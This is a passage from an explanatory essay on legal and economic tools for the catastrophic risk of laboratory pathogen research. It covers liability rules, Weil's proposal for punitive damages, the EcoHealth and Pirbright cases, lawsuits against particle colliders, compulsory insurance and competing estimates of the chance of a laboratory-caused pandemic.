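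Liability can also discourage people from learning about the risk. Ramakrishnan points out that a company which tests its products creates evidence that they can cause harm and that it knew this. He thinks strict liability might make the problem worse. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep logs linking it to an attack, while one that lets anyone download the model leaves victims with much less evidence. Fear of lawsuits can therefore favour the riskier kind of release. Similarly, a laboratory that sequences and catalogues every strain it makes helps investigators match an outbreak to one of its strains.

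Catastrophic research does about as badly on ability to pay as any activity could. The laboratory in the example could pay a thousandth of the harm. If the harm were human extinction, it would pay nothing, because no court, claimant or defendant would survive. Weil adds that a catastrophe short of extinction could also stop the courts from working. The people who run the laboratory would die in the worst catastrophes too, which gives them some reason for caution, but their own deaths are a minute part of the loss. Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company might well take that bet, although it is terrible for everybody else.

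A laboratory might also escape being sued. Victims of an outbreak may not know who caused it, whereas the victim of a car crash usually knows who was driving. The outbreak might have begun in nature or in any of several laboratories, and it may have spread through many countries by the time anyone investigates. NTI asks which country's courts would hear such a case, and notes that some losses may not appear immediately with a clear cause. If victims had only an even chance of proving their case, the laboratory in the example would gain $45,000 a year from the extra containment, half the earlier figure.

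Liability is cheaper to run than inspection, but not by much. Its costs, as Shavell describes them, are lawyers, litigants' time and courts, and most arise only after an accident. Inspectors visit every laboratory whether or not anything goes wrong. But few laboratories do work this dangerous, and inspecting them costs little compared with $90 million a year of expected harm.

Overall, the considerations favour regulation for this kind of research, and Shavell concludes that activities which seriously endanger health or the environment should face direct controls. He also warns that regulators often know too little about the risk, which is a reason to keep liability alongside the rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for giving liability the central role, in response to Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see it mainly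 as a way to fill gaps until better regulation exists. Weil's position depends on whether liability can be made to work when the injurer cannot pay.

### Richer defendants and minimum assets

One response is to let victims sue someone with more money, such as a parent company, a university or a funder. Shavell thinks this reduces risk to the extent that the richer party has assets at stake and can control what the laboratory does. In the example, a university with $10 billion would gain $900,000 a year from the extra containment, ten times the laboratory's own gain but still far short of $5 million. A charity that paid for one project among hundreds might have neither the money nor the control. It could stop funding the field, including the safer work.

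Many laboratories belong to governments, which have enough money to pay damages. But a minister does not lose personally when the treasury pays, and the cost falls on taxpayers, who include many of the victims. The Global Priorities Project, a policy group, considered such laboratories in *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences*. In a discussion of the proposal, its author points out that state backing gives nobody the right incentive if no one involved has thought about how much the state might have to pay. A commenter worries more about small limited-liability institutions that exist only to do one kind of dangerous research and have little to lose.

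Another remedy is to let only those with a minimum level of assets do the work, but that minimum is hard to set. A minimum of $1 billion would change nothing in the example, because the laboratory already has that much, and one of $56 billion would close nearly every laboratory in the world.

Shavell objects that such a rule shuts out people who could pay for the *risk* they impose but not for the accident. With the extra containment, the laboratory causes $10 million of expected harm a year, which an institution of its size might well afford. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again finds that asset requirements can improve decisions but may keep out some parties who ought to take part. A yearly charge or an insurance premium would fit the problem better.

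Criminal penalties do not depend on wealth. The director of a bankrupt laboratory can still go to prison, and that prospect may influence someone who would not worry about damages. Shavell cautions that punishment is expensive for society. Punishment also requires someone to trace the outbreak to the laboratory, which may be as hard for a prosecutor as for a claimant.

### Charging for catastrophes that did not happen

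In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes the most ambitious fix, a new use for punitive damages. Ordinary damages compensate victims for what they have lost. Courts sometimes add punitive damages, for instance when a company has hurt many people and only a few are likely to sue. Under Weil's proposal, if an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could have been far worse, the company would pay for both the harm it did and the catastrophe it risked.

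Weil reasons that because no court can collect after the worst disasters, the law can make companies pay for that risk only by charging them earlier, in cases where the courts still work and the defendant still has money. In one of his examples, an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and about $80 billion from the second, even counting only people alive today. The company would owe those sums in punitive damages, spread over the smaller cases that reveal the danger.

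Weil's formula first divides the total among claimants in proportion to their injuries, then adjusts each share according to how much preventing that kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. In a laboratory, better gloves might prevent needle injuries without making an airborne release any less likely, so a needle injury should carry small punitive damages, while an injury caused by a failed air filter should carry large ones.

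The repair can work in the laboratory example if small escapes, which infect a few people and die out, are 1,000 times as common as catastrophic ones, and the extra containment prevents nine-tenths of both. Each small escape then represents a thousandth of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the punitive award is $1 billion, which the laboratory can barely afford. Without the containment, the laboratory has a small escape about once in ten years and expects to pay $100 million a year. The containment cuts that to $10 million. Spending $5 million on containment therefore saves the laboratory $90 million, which gives it a reason to make the choice society would want.

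Now suppose small escapes are only ten times as common as catastrophic ones. Each represents a tenth of a catastrophe, so the proper award is $100 billion, but the laboratory still has only $1 billion. The containment now saves it $900,000 a year, so it again declines to adopt it. With these figures, small escapes have to be at least 56 times as common as catastrophic ones before punitive damages make the containment worth its cost to the laboratory.

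Weil accepts a version of this objection. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, he says it would not work well if decision-makers expected few small harms before a large one. He also warns that companies might try to eliminate the small harms that get them sued while doing little about the large ones. In the interview with AXRP, he says the small harms do not have to occur, as long as companies expect to pay for them if they do.

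How often a small accident would precede a catastrophe depends on the research. Laboratory workers sometimes catch the pathogens they study, and most such infections end with one person or a few, so work on known pathogens produces warnings. Work on mirror bacteria might not, because a bacterium that could not survive outside the laboratory would probably hurt nobody, and the first release of one that could survive might already be the catastrophe.

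Even where small escapes are common, somebody has to report them. A laboratory that would owe $1 billion for a brief infection among its staff has a strong motive not to report it. Ramakrishnan's worry about testing applies more strongly here, because the punitive award is so much larger than the harm that anyone outside would notice.

### What a jury would have to estimate

In the United States, a jury would usually set the award. The jury would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened, as a reasonable person would have seen it when the laboratory made its decision. Weil expects each side to call experts, as they do now when juries put a price on pain and suffering. He argues that each estimate need not be accurate. If the estimates are right on average, laboratories will still expect to pay about the right amount.

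The estimates could differ widely. The same physicists published upper limits on the danger from the RHIC collider that differed by a factor of a hundred. Rhee argues in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages* that rare and very large awards are already the main problem with punitive damages, because they are unpredictable and can push a firm into financial distress.

Random errors in jury awards also stop cancelling out once a defendant can go bankrupt. Suppose the right award is $1 billion, and half of all juries award $100 million while the other half award $1.9 billion. The average award is correct, but a laboratory with $1 billion can pay only $1 billion of the larger award, so its average payment is $550 million. This shortfall grows as the right award approaches the laboratory's total assets.

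The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula instead, in which damages for an AI accident rise with the number of listed warning signs it displays. This would leave juries less to decide. Weil finds the formula somewhat arbitrary, and thinks juries would still have to judge many of the signs because they are matters of degree. He concedes that his own formula needs numbers that are hard to estimate, but argues that regulators have a harder task because they must know both how large the risk is and what to do about it. The added difficulty is smaller for a pathogen laboratory than for an AI company, because engineers know a good deal about air filters, drains and airlocks.

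Weil's plan would also require a change in the law, because American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make that change.

### Benefits that go to other people

Successful repairs strengthen a different objection, which is that research often helps people who pay nothing for it. The earlier study was worth $4 million to the laboratory and cost $5 million in care and expected harm. If it also gave the public $20 million of benefit through better vaccines, it would be well worth doing. Strict liability would still make the laboratory drop it, because the laboratory would pay for all of the harm and receive only a sixth of the benefit. Under negligence, the study would go ahead.

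Ramakrishnan regards this as a powerful argument against strict liability for AI developers, whose models have a vast range of uses. He thinks liability has probably driven some useful products, including vaccines, off the market. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits directly and still make developers pay for the harm. The Global Priorities Project makes a similar point about laboratories, which receive public funding because their work helps other people. It adds that if laboratories do not pay for the risks, the public is in effect subsidising unsafe research relative to safe research.

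Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies could be precise enough. A developer with a generous general subsidy would still have reason to block any answer that might lead to a lawsuit, including answers that help most of the people who ask. The problem is smaller for laboratories because funders usually choose research project by project. In the example, a funder that wanted the vaccine study would have to add just over $1 million to make it worthwhile for the laboratory. If a safer method could give the same result, the laboratory would have reason to use it and keep the difference. The funder would still have to judge what the study was worth to the public, and Gryphon could not quantify the benefits of the flu experiments.

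## What courts can do under existing law

A victim who sues a laboratory over an outbreak has to show that the laboratory owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss of a kind that courts compensate. The claim also fails if the laboratory has legal immunity, and a victim who wins will recover little if the laboratory has no money. The calculations so far leave out these obstacles because they assume that a laboratory that causes an outbreak will have to pay for it.

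Knowledge of the incentives that liability creates in the life sciences, and of whether they change what scientists do, is limited, according to *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?*, a RAND report by Anderson, Epstein and colleagues (2026). Past cases offer a laboratory's lawyers little guidance, because none of the claims over escaped pathogens described below ended with a court finding that a laboratory had been careless.

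### Who owes a duty to whom

Several recent American cases concern EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied diseases that spread between animals and people. Between 2014 and 2019 it passed some of its US government grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. People who had caught COVID-19, or whose relatives had died of it, sued EcoHealth, alleging that the virus had leaked from the Wuhan laboratory. The courts dismissed the cases without deciding whether it had. They did so at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy.

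Susan Heath, whose husband died in 2021, alleged that EcoHealth had funded a laboratory with serious safety problems without supervising or controlling it. In *Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that this lack of control defeated her claim. Under New York law, a defendant has a duty to protect people from a third party only if it actually controls the third party or has a special relationship with the victim. Even if EcoHealth could have foreseen the harm, that alone would not have created a duty.

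The trial judge, Jennifer Rochon, had compared the case with one in which New York's highest court found that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with their guns. She also worried about the number of possible claims. She followed an earlier ruling, in a case brought by Kathleen McKinniss and others, that put the number of potential claimants at over 770 million. EcoHealth's grant gave the Wuhan institute a little over $76,000 in 2019, or about a hundredth of a cent per potential claimant.

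If a funder cannot influence a laboratory, this result fits Shavell's view that suing a richer party reduces risk only to the extent that the party has control. But funders can often choose how much control to have. A funder could make safety inspections a condition of its grants, but under this rule the inspections might make it liable, so its lawyers have a reason to advise against them.

The rulings also fit poorly with the economic theory. In Shavell's model, greater potential harm justifies more care, but the judges treated the huge number of potential victims as a reason to find no duty at all. They reasoned that a duty would make EcoHealth the insurer of everyone on Earth, and they feared that liability on that scale would discourage research needed to prevent or cure future pandemics. That concern is serious, but it applies much less to making a more transmissible virus than to collecting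 samples from bats.

It is less clear whether a laboratory would be liable if it let out its own virus. Rochon distinguished EcoHealth from manufacturers in another New York case, who owed a duty to people who drank groundwater their plants had contaminated with a chemical. A laboratory that runs its own experiments looks more like those manufacturers than like a funder, but the victims of a pandemic are not a limited group like a factory's neighbours. In September 2025, a New York state appeals court required a "specific duty" to the claimants, not just a general duty to society (*Golden v. EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*, on FindLaw). A laboratory would surely argue that it owed no specific duty to a stranger on another continent.

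Claims over deliberate misuse would face a further difficulty, because researchers who published a method would have had no control over an attacker who used it to make a pathogen. A court that followed the handgun case would probably dismiss a claim against them.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous work

Strict liability would spare a claimant from proving carelessness. The modern rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. As Johnson explains, the judges held that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do damage if it escapes is liable for that damage. American courts apply a similar rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. New York judges weigh six factors, none decisive alone, to determine whether an activity qualifies.

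Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an advocacy group, fears that the COVID-19 cases could exempt all scientific research from this rule. The table lists what courts applying New York law have written about research, along with possible replies, some of them from LASST.

| Factor that favours strict liability | The courts on research in general | A reply for work on potential pandemic pathogens |
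|---|---|---|
| The risk of harm is high | Laboratory accidents are rare | LASST argues that they are more common than people assume |
| The harm is likely to be great | Research is unlikely to do great harm | A single escape could start a pandemic |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Safety protocols can deal with it | Proper care may still leave some risk |
| The activity is uncommon | Biomedical research is common | Few laboratories make new transmissible strains |
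| The place is unsuitable | A laboratory is the right place for research | It is the wrong place if its containment is too weak |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Coronavirus research is extremely valuable | An estimate LASST cites finds that identifying new pandemic viruses does more harm than good |

Whether an activity counts as abnormally dangerous depends largely on how broadly a judge defines it. Blasting with dynamite is the textbook example, and no judge asks whether construction as a whole is dangerous. In Heath's appeal, the Second Circuit weighed the value of "biomedical research" in general, despite a brief from LASST and two scientists. The judges in *Golden* were more careful, asking whether each defendant's own conduct was abnormally dangerous. They found that merely paying for research was not, which leaves room for a claim against a laboratory that does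 the dangerous work itself.

Heath's complaint also hurt her case by blaming EcoHealth for its lack of oversight. The Second Circuit took this as an implicit admission that reasonable care could have reduced the risk. The inference is weak, because better precautions can make an escape rarer without ruling it out. In the hypothetical study described earlier, the best level of care still left a 3% chance of an accident.

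LASST asks for strict liability only where a laboratory works on potential pandemic pathogens at a biosafety level that provides too little containment. This may be too modest to change much, because such a laboratory is probably negligent anyway. Strict liability matters most for laboratories that take every reasonable precaution and still expose strangers to a large risk, and LASST's proposal would not cover those laboratories.

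### Tracing an outbreak to its source

Under either kind of liability, a claimant must show that the laboratory caused the outbreak. A claimant who relies on negligence must also show what the laboratory did wrong. The 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth disease from Pirbright was unusually easy to trace to the site. Mondaq's *Environmental torts and pure economic loss* reports that the disease first appeared on a farm three miles away. But two organisations worked at the Pirbright site, the Institute for Animal Health and the company Merial, and nobody could show which of them had been negligent.

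In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that their account is more likely true than not. Suppose the evidence about an outbreak gives a 40% chance that it began in one laboratory, a 40% chance that it began in another and a 20% chance that it began in nature. A claimant would normally lose against both laboratories, even though there is an 80% chance that the outbreak began in one of them. So neither laboratory would expect to pay damages for an escape that leaves evidence like this.

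Courts occasionally relax the rule. In 1948 the Supreme Court of California allowed a man to recover damages from two hunters who had both fired carelessly towards him, though he could not tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Both hunters had been careless, but one of the two laboratories may have done nothing wrong.

When an outbreak begins abroad, the best evidence may be laboratory records that the court cannot order released. The trial judge in *Golden* accepted, without hearing evidence, that scientists and intelligence agencies disagree about where COVID-19 came from. The appeals judges refused to accept even that, because they thought the question too complex to address without expert help.

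### Losses that courts do not compensate

Some victims cannot recover their losses even if they prove that a laboratory's negligence caused them. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), the claimants were auctioneers who lost business when an outbreak closed cattle markets. The judge, Widgery, noted that such an outbreak would also hurt others, including farmers unable to move their cattle, transport contractors without work, dairymen short of milk and sellers of cattle feed. He held that the institute owed a duty of care to people whose cattle might catch the disease, but not to the auctioneers, who owned nothing that the virus could damage. Lawyers call losses like theirs pure economic loss because they do not result from injury to the claimant's own body or property.

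The same issue decided the lawsuit over the 2007 escape. Fourteen farmers sued the institute, Merial and the government. According to FarmingUK's *Landmark court decision*, the seven whose animals had caught the disease settled before the hearing, so liability had some effect even though nobody had proved who was at fault. The other seven had lost money in other ways while the whole of England was a restricted zone and farmers could not export animals to the European Union. They argued negligence, nuisance and *Rylands v Fletcher*, and in March 2009 the judge rejected all three arguments. One reason, according to the case note *D Pride and Partners v Institute for Animal Health*, was that the duty they proposed would have covered too many people.

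This rule weakens the incentive to take care. In the study from the previous section, an accident would cause $100 million of harm, and the best choice was to spend $2 million on precautions. If three-quarters of that harm were pure economic loss, courts would make the laboratory pay only $25 million. Under strict liability, its expected total cost, including precautions, would then be $2.75 million if it spent $2 million on precautions but $2.25 million if it spent $1 million. It would therefore spend $1 million, and the chance of an accident would rise from 3% to 5%.

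The courts' reason for the rule is that nobody can say in advance where the economic effects of an outbreak will stop. Mondaq (2009) notes that the decision reassures liability insurers, who would otherwise face claims without a clear limit. But the rule excludes a type of loss that a pandemic would produce on an enormous scale, such as a restaurant's losses from closing during a lockdown. Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009) describes the ruling as limiting liability for losses caused by government measures in response to an environmental disaster.

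Death and illness are physical harms, so the rule does not exclude them, but the number of victims can still count against a claim. The claimants in *Golden* also alleged a public nuisance, which requires an injury different in kind from what the public suffers. The judges accepted that physical injury normally qualifies, but they rejected the claim, reasoning that everyone infected by a new virus suffers the same kind of injury.

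### Governments as defendants

Governments own or fund many of the laboratories that work on dangerous pathogens, and nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims for damages over the negligent or wrongful acts of federal employees.

The most important limit is the discretionary-function exception. It protects decisions that call for judgment, even if an official abuses that judgment, because Congress did not want courts to second-guess policy decisions through claims for damages. Johnson concludes that the exception prevents lawsuits over whether an agency's experiment poses too much risk. A narrower claim may survive, because the Supreme Court held in 1988, in the case of a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine, that the exception does not protect officials who ignore a specific mandatory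 rule. A federal laboratory that skipped a required filter test could therefore be liable, while an agency that chose to create a dangerous strain probably could not. An agency that writes detailed safety rules for its staff also makes itself easier to sue.

The Supreme Court also held in 1972 that the Act does not allow strict liability, and in 2004 that it does not cover injuries suffered abroad, even if the negligence occurred in the United States. If a virus escaped from a federal laboratory in Maryland and reached France, people who fell ill there would have no claim under the Act.

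Foreign governments also have immunity, which helps explain why American claimants pursued a New York non-profit. Missouri did sue China and the Wuhan institute. An appeals court dismissed nearly all of the case on immunity grounds, leaving only a claim that China had hoarded protective equipment. In 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion on that claim. China had not taken part in the case and rejected the judgment, so Missouri had to look for Chinese assets to seize.

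Collecting damages from a private laboratory would be difficult because, as the previous section explained, the harm can far exceed the laboratory's assets. Governments can set up compensation schemes instead of leaving victims to sue, but these schemes face legal problems too. In another RAND study, *Assigning Responsibility Following a Catastrophe*, Pace and Dixon (2017) advise planners to expect a challenge in the appeal courts and to prepare for claimants to leave the scheme in large numbers.

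### Suits to stop an experiment

Since damages come too late for the worst outcomes, a claimant might ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the work before it does any harm. Courts have long had the power to stop activities that threaten life. In a 1946 case about a coal mine that endangered the railway above it, an American appeals court declared that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would shut the railway too, because running trains also carries some risk to life.

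The best-known attempt to use this power against scientific research concerned CERN's Large Hadron Collider, on the border of France and Switzerland. Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, and Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer in Hawaii, feared that the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They sued CERN and several American agencies in Hawaii. In September 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, for lack of jurisdiction. The ABA Journal's *Judge Tosses Doomsday Lawsuit for Lack of Jurisdiction* reports that she considered the United States' financial contribution too small to give the court jurisdiction.

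An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reports that the judges found Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and so lacked standing, which is the right to bring a case. They added that the US government did not control the collider. EcoHealth escaped liability for much the same reason, a lack of control over the research. Someone who pays for risky research without running it is hard to sue successfully, whether before or after the harm occurs.

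Courts need some test like "credible threat", or anyone who could describe a vivid enough scenario could stop any experiment. But a judge who applies the test at the start of a case has to form a view of the science before a full hearing.

Earlier suits were no more successful. Wagner sued in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000 over the RHIC collider. In 1997 others tried to stop the launch of Cassini, a spacecraft that carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium. The Cassini judge considered figures for the risks and costs before refusing to stop the launch, but Johnson finds that none of these cases produced a meaningful review of whether the risk was acceptable. Wagner achieved more by writing to *Scientific American*. His letter prompted the press coverage that led Brookhaven to commission its safety report.

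Johnson attributes much of this to a gap in American law. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 offers only damages after harm has occurred. The Administrative Procedure Act, passed the same year, lets courts overturn "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions by federal agencies, but Congress wrote it mainly for agencies that issue rules and licences. Federal agencies did little large-scale science at the time, and the Centers for Disease Control and the Atomic Energy Commission were founded weeks later. The Act also exempts decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion. The Supreme Court once called this exemption very narrow, in a case about building a motorway through a Memphis park, but later rulings have been inconsistent. Johnson thinks a determined judge could use the Act to review a dangerous experiment, though no judge is obliged to.

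Independent regulators could in principle fill this gap instead of courts. In the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied outside regulation of the Department of Energy's facilities and recommended it, but the effort stalled.

### Judging the assessment and not the physics

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson argues that courts can examine how scientists concluded that an experiment was safe, even though a judge cannot settle an argument about black holes. He suggests asking whether the assessors have careers or friendships at stake, and whether their organisation makes dissent difficult. Courts can also consider the length of the argument, because a long chain of reasoning contains many more judgment calls that loyalty could influence than a simple calculation does. A judge can also compare what experts say about their own project with what they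 say about risks elsewhere.

CERN does poorly on these tests. All five members of its safety group came from its own theory division. Its reasons for confidence also kept changing. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that CERN's new one might. CERN then relied on a theory that small black holes evaporate. After a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004, CERN commissioned the analysis it published in 2008. John Ellis, one of its leading theorists, later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". Its chief science officer said that staff had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small.

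Johnson cites the physicist Lisa Randall as an example of inconsistency. She wrote after the financial crisis that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest, and that unlikely events deserve attention if they could do enough damage. Yet she considered it safe to ignore the remaining uncertainty about the collider. Randall admitted that she did not quite know how to deal with the limits of relying on experts.

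Johnson acknowledges that none of this shows the collider was dangerous, and some of it has an innocent explanation. When physicists found a weakness in their argument, CERN paid for a better one, as a responsible laboratory should. The 2008 analysis no longer depended on evaporation alone.

The main objection to Johnson's proposal is that judges lack the competence to decide such cases well and would stop valuable work. He accepts that the cases would be extremely challenging. His method doesn't require judges to assess the physics, but it may not separate dangerous experiments from safe ones. In a new field, nearly everyone who understands the experiment has some connection to it, and the safety argument is usually complicated. The collider would have given a judge grounds for suspicion, yet it has run without causing a disaster. An injunction would have delayed its discovery of the Higgs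 boson, a particle that physicists had sought for decades.

Multiple possible lawsuits make the problem worse, because any one of several courts could wrongly stop a sound experiment. Opponents have already tried more than one court.

A judge could reduce the harm from mistakes by choosing a milder order. American courts often send a poorly reasoned decision back to the agency, and a judge could similarly order a new safety assessment from people who have no stake in the experiment. Had a court done this for RHIC, outsiders might have found the flaw in its safety argument before the machine started. The delay would be justified only if the new assessors had a fair chance of learning something. Johnson's tests seem better suited to deciding when to ask for a second opinion than whether an experiment should go ahead.

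Even this would work better for colliders than for biology. A collider takes years to build, costs billions and is impossible to hide, so opponents have time to go to court. A virologist can alter a strain in an ordinary laboratory building, and the public may first hear of the experiment when a journal publishes the results.

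## Compulsory insurance and charges for risk

A laboratory could pay for the risk of an experiment before starting it, in addition to any damages afterwards. The price would then be in the project's budget, so the people deciding whether to fund the work could weigh it against what they hoped to learn.

*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed a way to price the risk of the gain-of-function experiments that the US government had stopped funding. Independent experts would estimate the expected damage from each project, and funders would count that figure as part of its cost. If two flu studies had equal scientific merit, the riskier one would cost more, so a funder would have a reason to prefer the other. The same three authors developed the idea in Farquhar et al. (2017).

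### From application to payment

The price could come from an insurer or from the government. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe both routes without choosing between them.

| Stage | Compulsory insurance | Central charge |
|---|---|---|
| Before any application | Lawmakers make laboratories strictly liable for accidents in a listed class of research, and decide which losses count | A public body commissions a risk assessment for each class of research |
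| Application | An insurer quotes a premium | The laboratory adds the charge for its class of work |
| Funding decision | Reviewers compare the project's merit with its full cost, including the premium | Reviewers do the same with the charge |
| During the work | The insurer can inspect the laboratory and enforce the policy's conditions | The money goes to a central authority, most naturally the health and disaster agencies |
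| After an accident | Victims claim, the laboratory pays the first part of the loss, and the insurer pays the rest up to a cap | The state pays, and nobody has to prove which laboratory was responsible |

To set a charge, the public body would convert deaths into money, using a figure such as the $10 million per life that American regulators use. The laboratory in the earlier example has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, so its charge would be $100 million a year. The extra containment would cost $5 million and cut the charge to $10 million, so the laboratory would install it.

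Insurance gives a much weaker incentive if the insurer's payout is capped at $1 billion. The insurer would charge $100,000 a year, before overheads and profit. The extra containment would cut that by only $90,000, the same saving that was too small to persuade the laboratory when it had no insurance. The laboratory would add the containment only if the cap were at least about $56 billion, the same threshold that applied to its assets when it was uninsured.

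Farquhar and colleagues accept that insurance needs a cap, because a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, which insure other insurers. They think a large enough cap would still make laboratories more careful, and they want regulators to manage the most extreme risks. In an early version of the proposal, the Global Priorities Project suggested a limit "perhaps in the billions of dollars". A limit of that size would be too low to make the laboratory in this example buy the containment.

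### Theft, attack and published methods

A central charge can cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents, because the laboratory pays in advance and nobody has to trace an attack back to it. Insurance can cover part of the same risk. The Global Priorities Project suggested making laboratories liable only for the direct consequences of their work, including the deliberate release of a virus they had made. Under that rule, the insurer would have to pay if a technician stole and released the virus, so it would have a reason to ask who has access to it. The insurance would not cover an attack by a stranger who recreated the virus from a published paper.

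Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention market-share liability as a possible solution to this problem. Under that rule, when nobody can tell whose product injured the victim, the companies that sold the same harmful product divide the damages in proportion to their sales. But a laboratory's share of a published idea would be hard to determine.

The central charge has a different weakness, because someone must estimate how likely an attack is. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, a summary of the Gryphon study that he led, Casagrande (2016) instead calculated how often an attack would have to happen to be as dangerous as laboratory accidents. He found that the risks would be equal if someone covertly infected a member of the public, for example with a stolen sample, once every 50 to 200 years. Such an infection is much more likely to start an outbreak than an accident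 at work, because laboratories monitor the health of their staff and can isolate them. Judging by how often people have stolen such material in the past, he concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety.

Casagrande also found that new flu studies added little information risk, because scientists had already published methods for making nearly all the dangerous changes. He thought a significant risk remained for coronaviruses. This suggests that a charge for dangerous information should fall mostly on the first team to publish it. But the assessor would have to set that charge before the experiment, when nobody knows what the team will discover.

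### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

Both routes depend on an estimate of the accident risk, and specialists have disagreed about it by a factor of millions.

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated that a laboratory working on a new transmissible flu strain would have a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. It multiplied the rate of laboratory infections by the chance that one would spread around the world. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, reported four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years from 2004 to 2010, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of flu outbreaks put the chance of global spread from one such infection at 5% to 60%. Records from a US government institute gave a higher estimate of 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker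 per year.

Ron Fouchier, whose group in Rotterdam had made one of the disputed H5N1 strains, objected that these figures ignored his laboratory's precautions. In a January 2015 letter, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he recalculated both parts of the risk.

- **Infection.** None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he began with less than one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He divided this by ten to allow for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs. He then cut it by 65% for vaccination and by 80% for antiviral drugs.
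- **Spread.** He divided the 5% to 60% range by 100 because vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker less contagious. He divided it by another 100 because the worker would be in quarantine, and by two because a strain adapted to ferrets would spread less well among people.

He concluded that, with a staff of ten, an infection would spread to anybody else less than once in 33 billion years, which is about seven times the age of the Earth.

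Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, answered that no data supported the factor of ten or the factor of 100 for quarantine. They thought vaccination and drugs would make a worker five to eight times less contagious, not 100 times. Some of the original infections had occurred among workers who already had such protection, so Fouchier was counting its benefit twice. Quarantine also helps only if someone notices the exposure. In three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff wrongly thought dangerous material was safe and sent it out of high-containment laboratories, whose precautions could not protect the people who received it.

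They were right to distrust Fouchier's figure, which is the product of several guesses. Ord and colleagues' argument about very small numbers applies to it. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that his reasoning is wrong and the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby is correct instead. The risk is then about one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times what he calculated. His precautions may still make his laboratory much safer than average, but nobody has measured by how much.

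Gryphon's figures come from a more detailed model of how infections leave a laboratory and spread. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses them to estimate that the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States is 0.002% to 0.1%. It then doubles the range to allow for misuse and multiplies it by four, assuming that the country does a quarter of the world's relevant research.

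| Estimate | What it covers | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | A pandemic from one laboratory | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Gryphon's range | An accidental pandemic from all relevant US research | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | A pandemic from such research anywhere, including misuse | About 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 125 |
| Fouchier | An infection that spreads beyond one worker in his laboratory | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

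The disagreement matters even more when deaths are given a dollar value. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a flu pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, or roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion people. At $10 million a life, their estimates imply a charge of between $17 billion and $16 trillion a year for one laboratory. Fouchier's probability implies a charge of less than $500,000 a year, even with the worst of those death tolls, which he considers unrealistic.

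Even if an assessor thought Fouchier was 99% likely to be right, the remaining 1% would justify a charge of about $170 million a year, based on his critics' lowest estimate. No ordinary grant could cover that. A charge equal to the expected harm may therefore amount to a ban on the most dangerous experiments, unless the assessor is almost certain that the critics are wrong.

### Pricing without a record of losses

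Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for a pandemic started by a laboratory. American records for 2004 to 2010 contain 639 reports of releases and 11 infections, but no deaths or spread to other people, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Gryphon Scientific knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal flu. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) calls this remarkable and quotes Gryphon's admission that some infections may have happened anyway.

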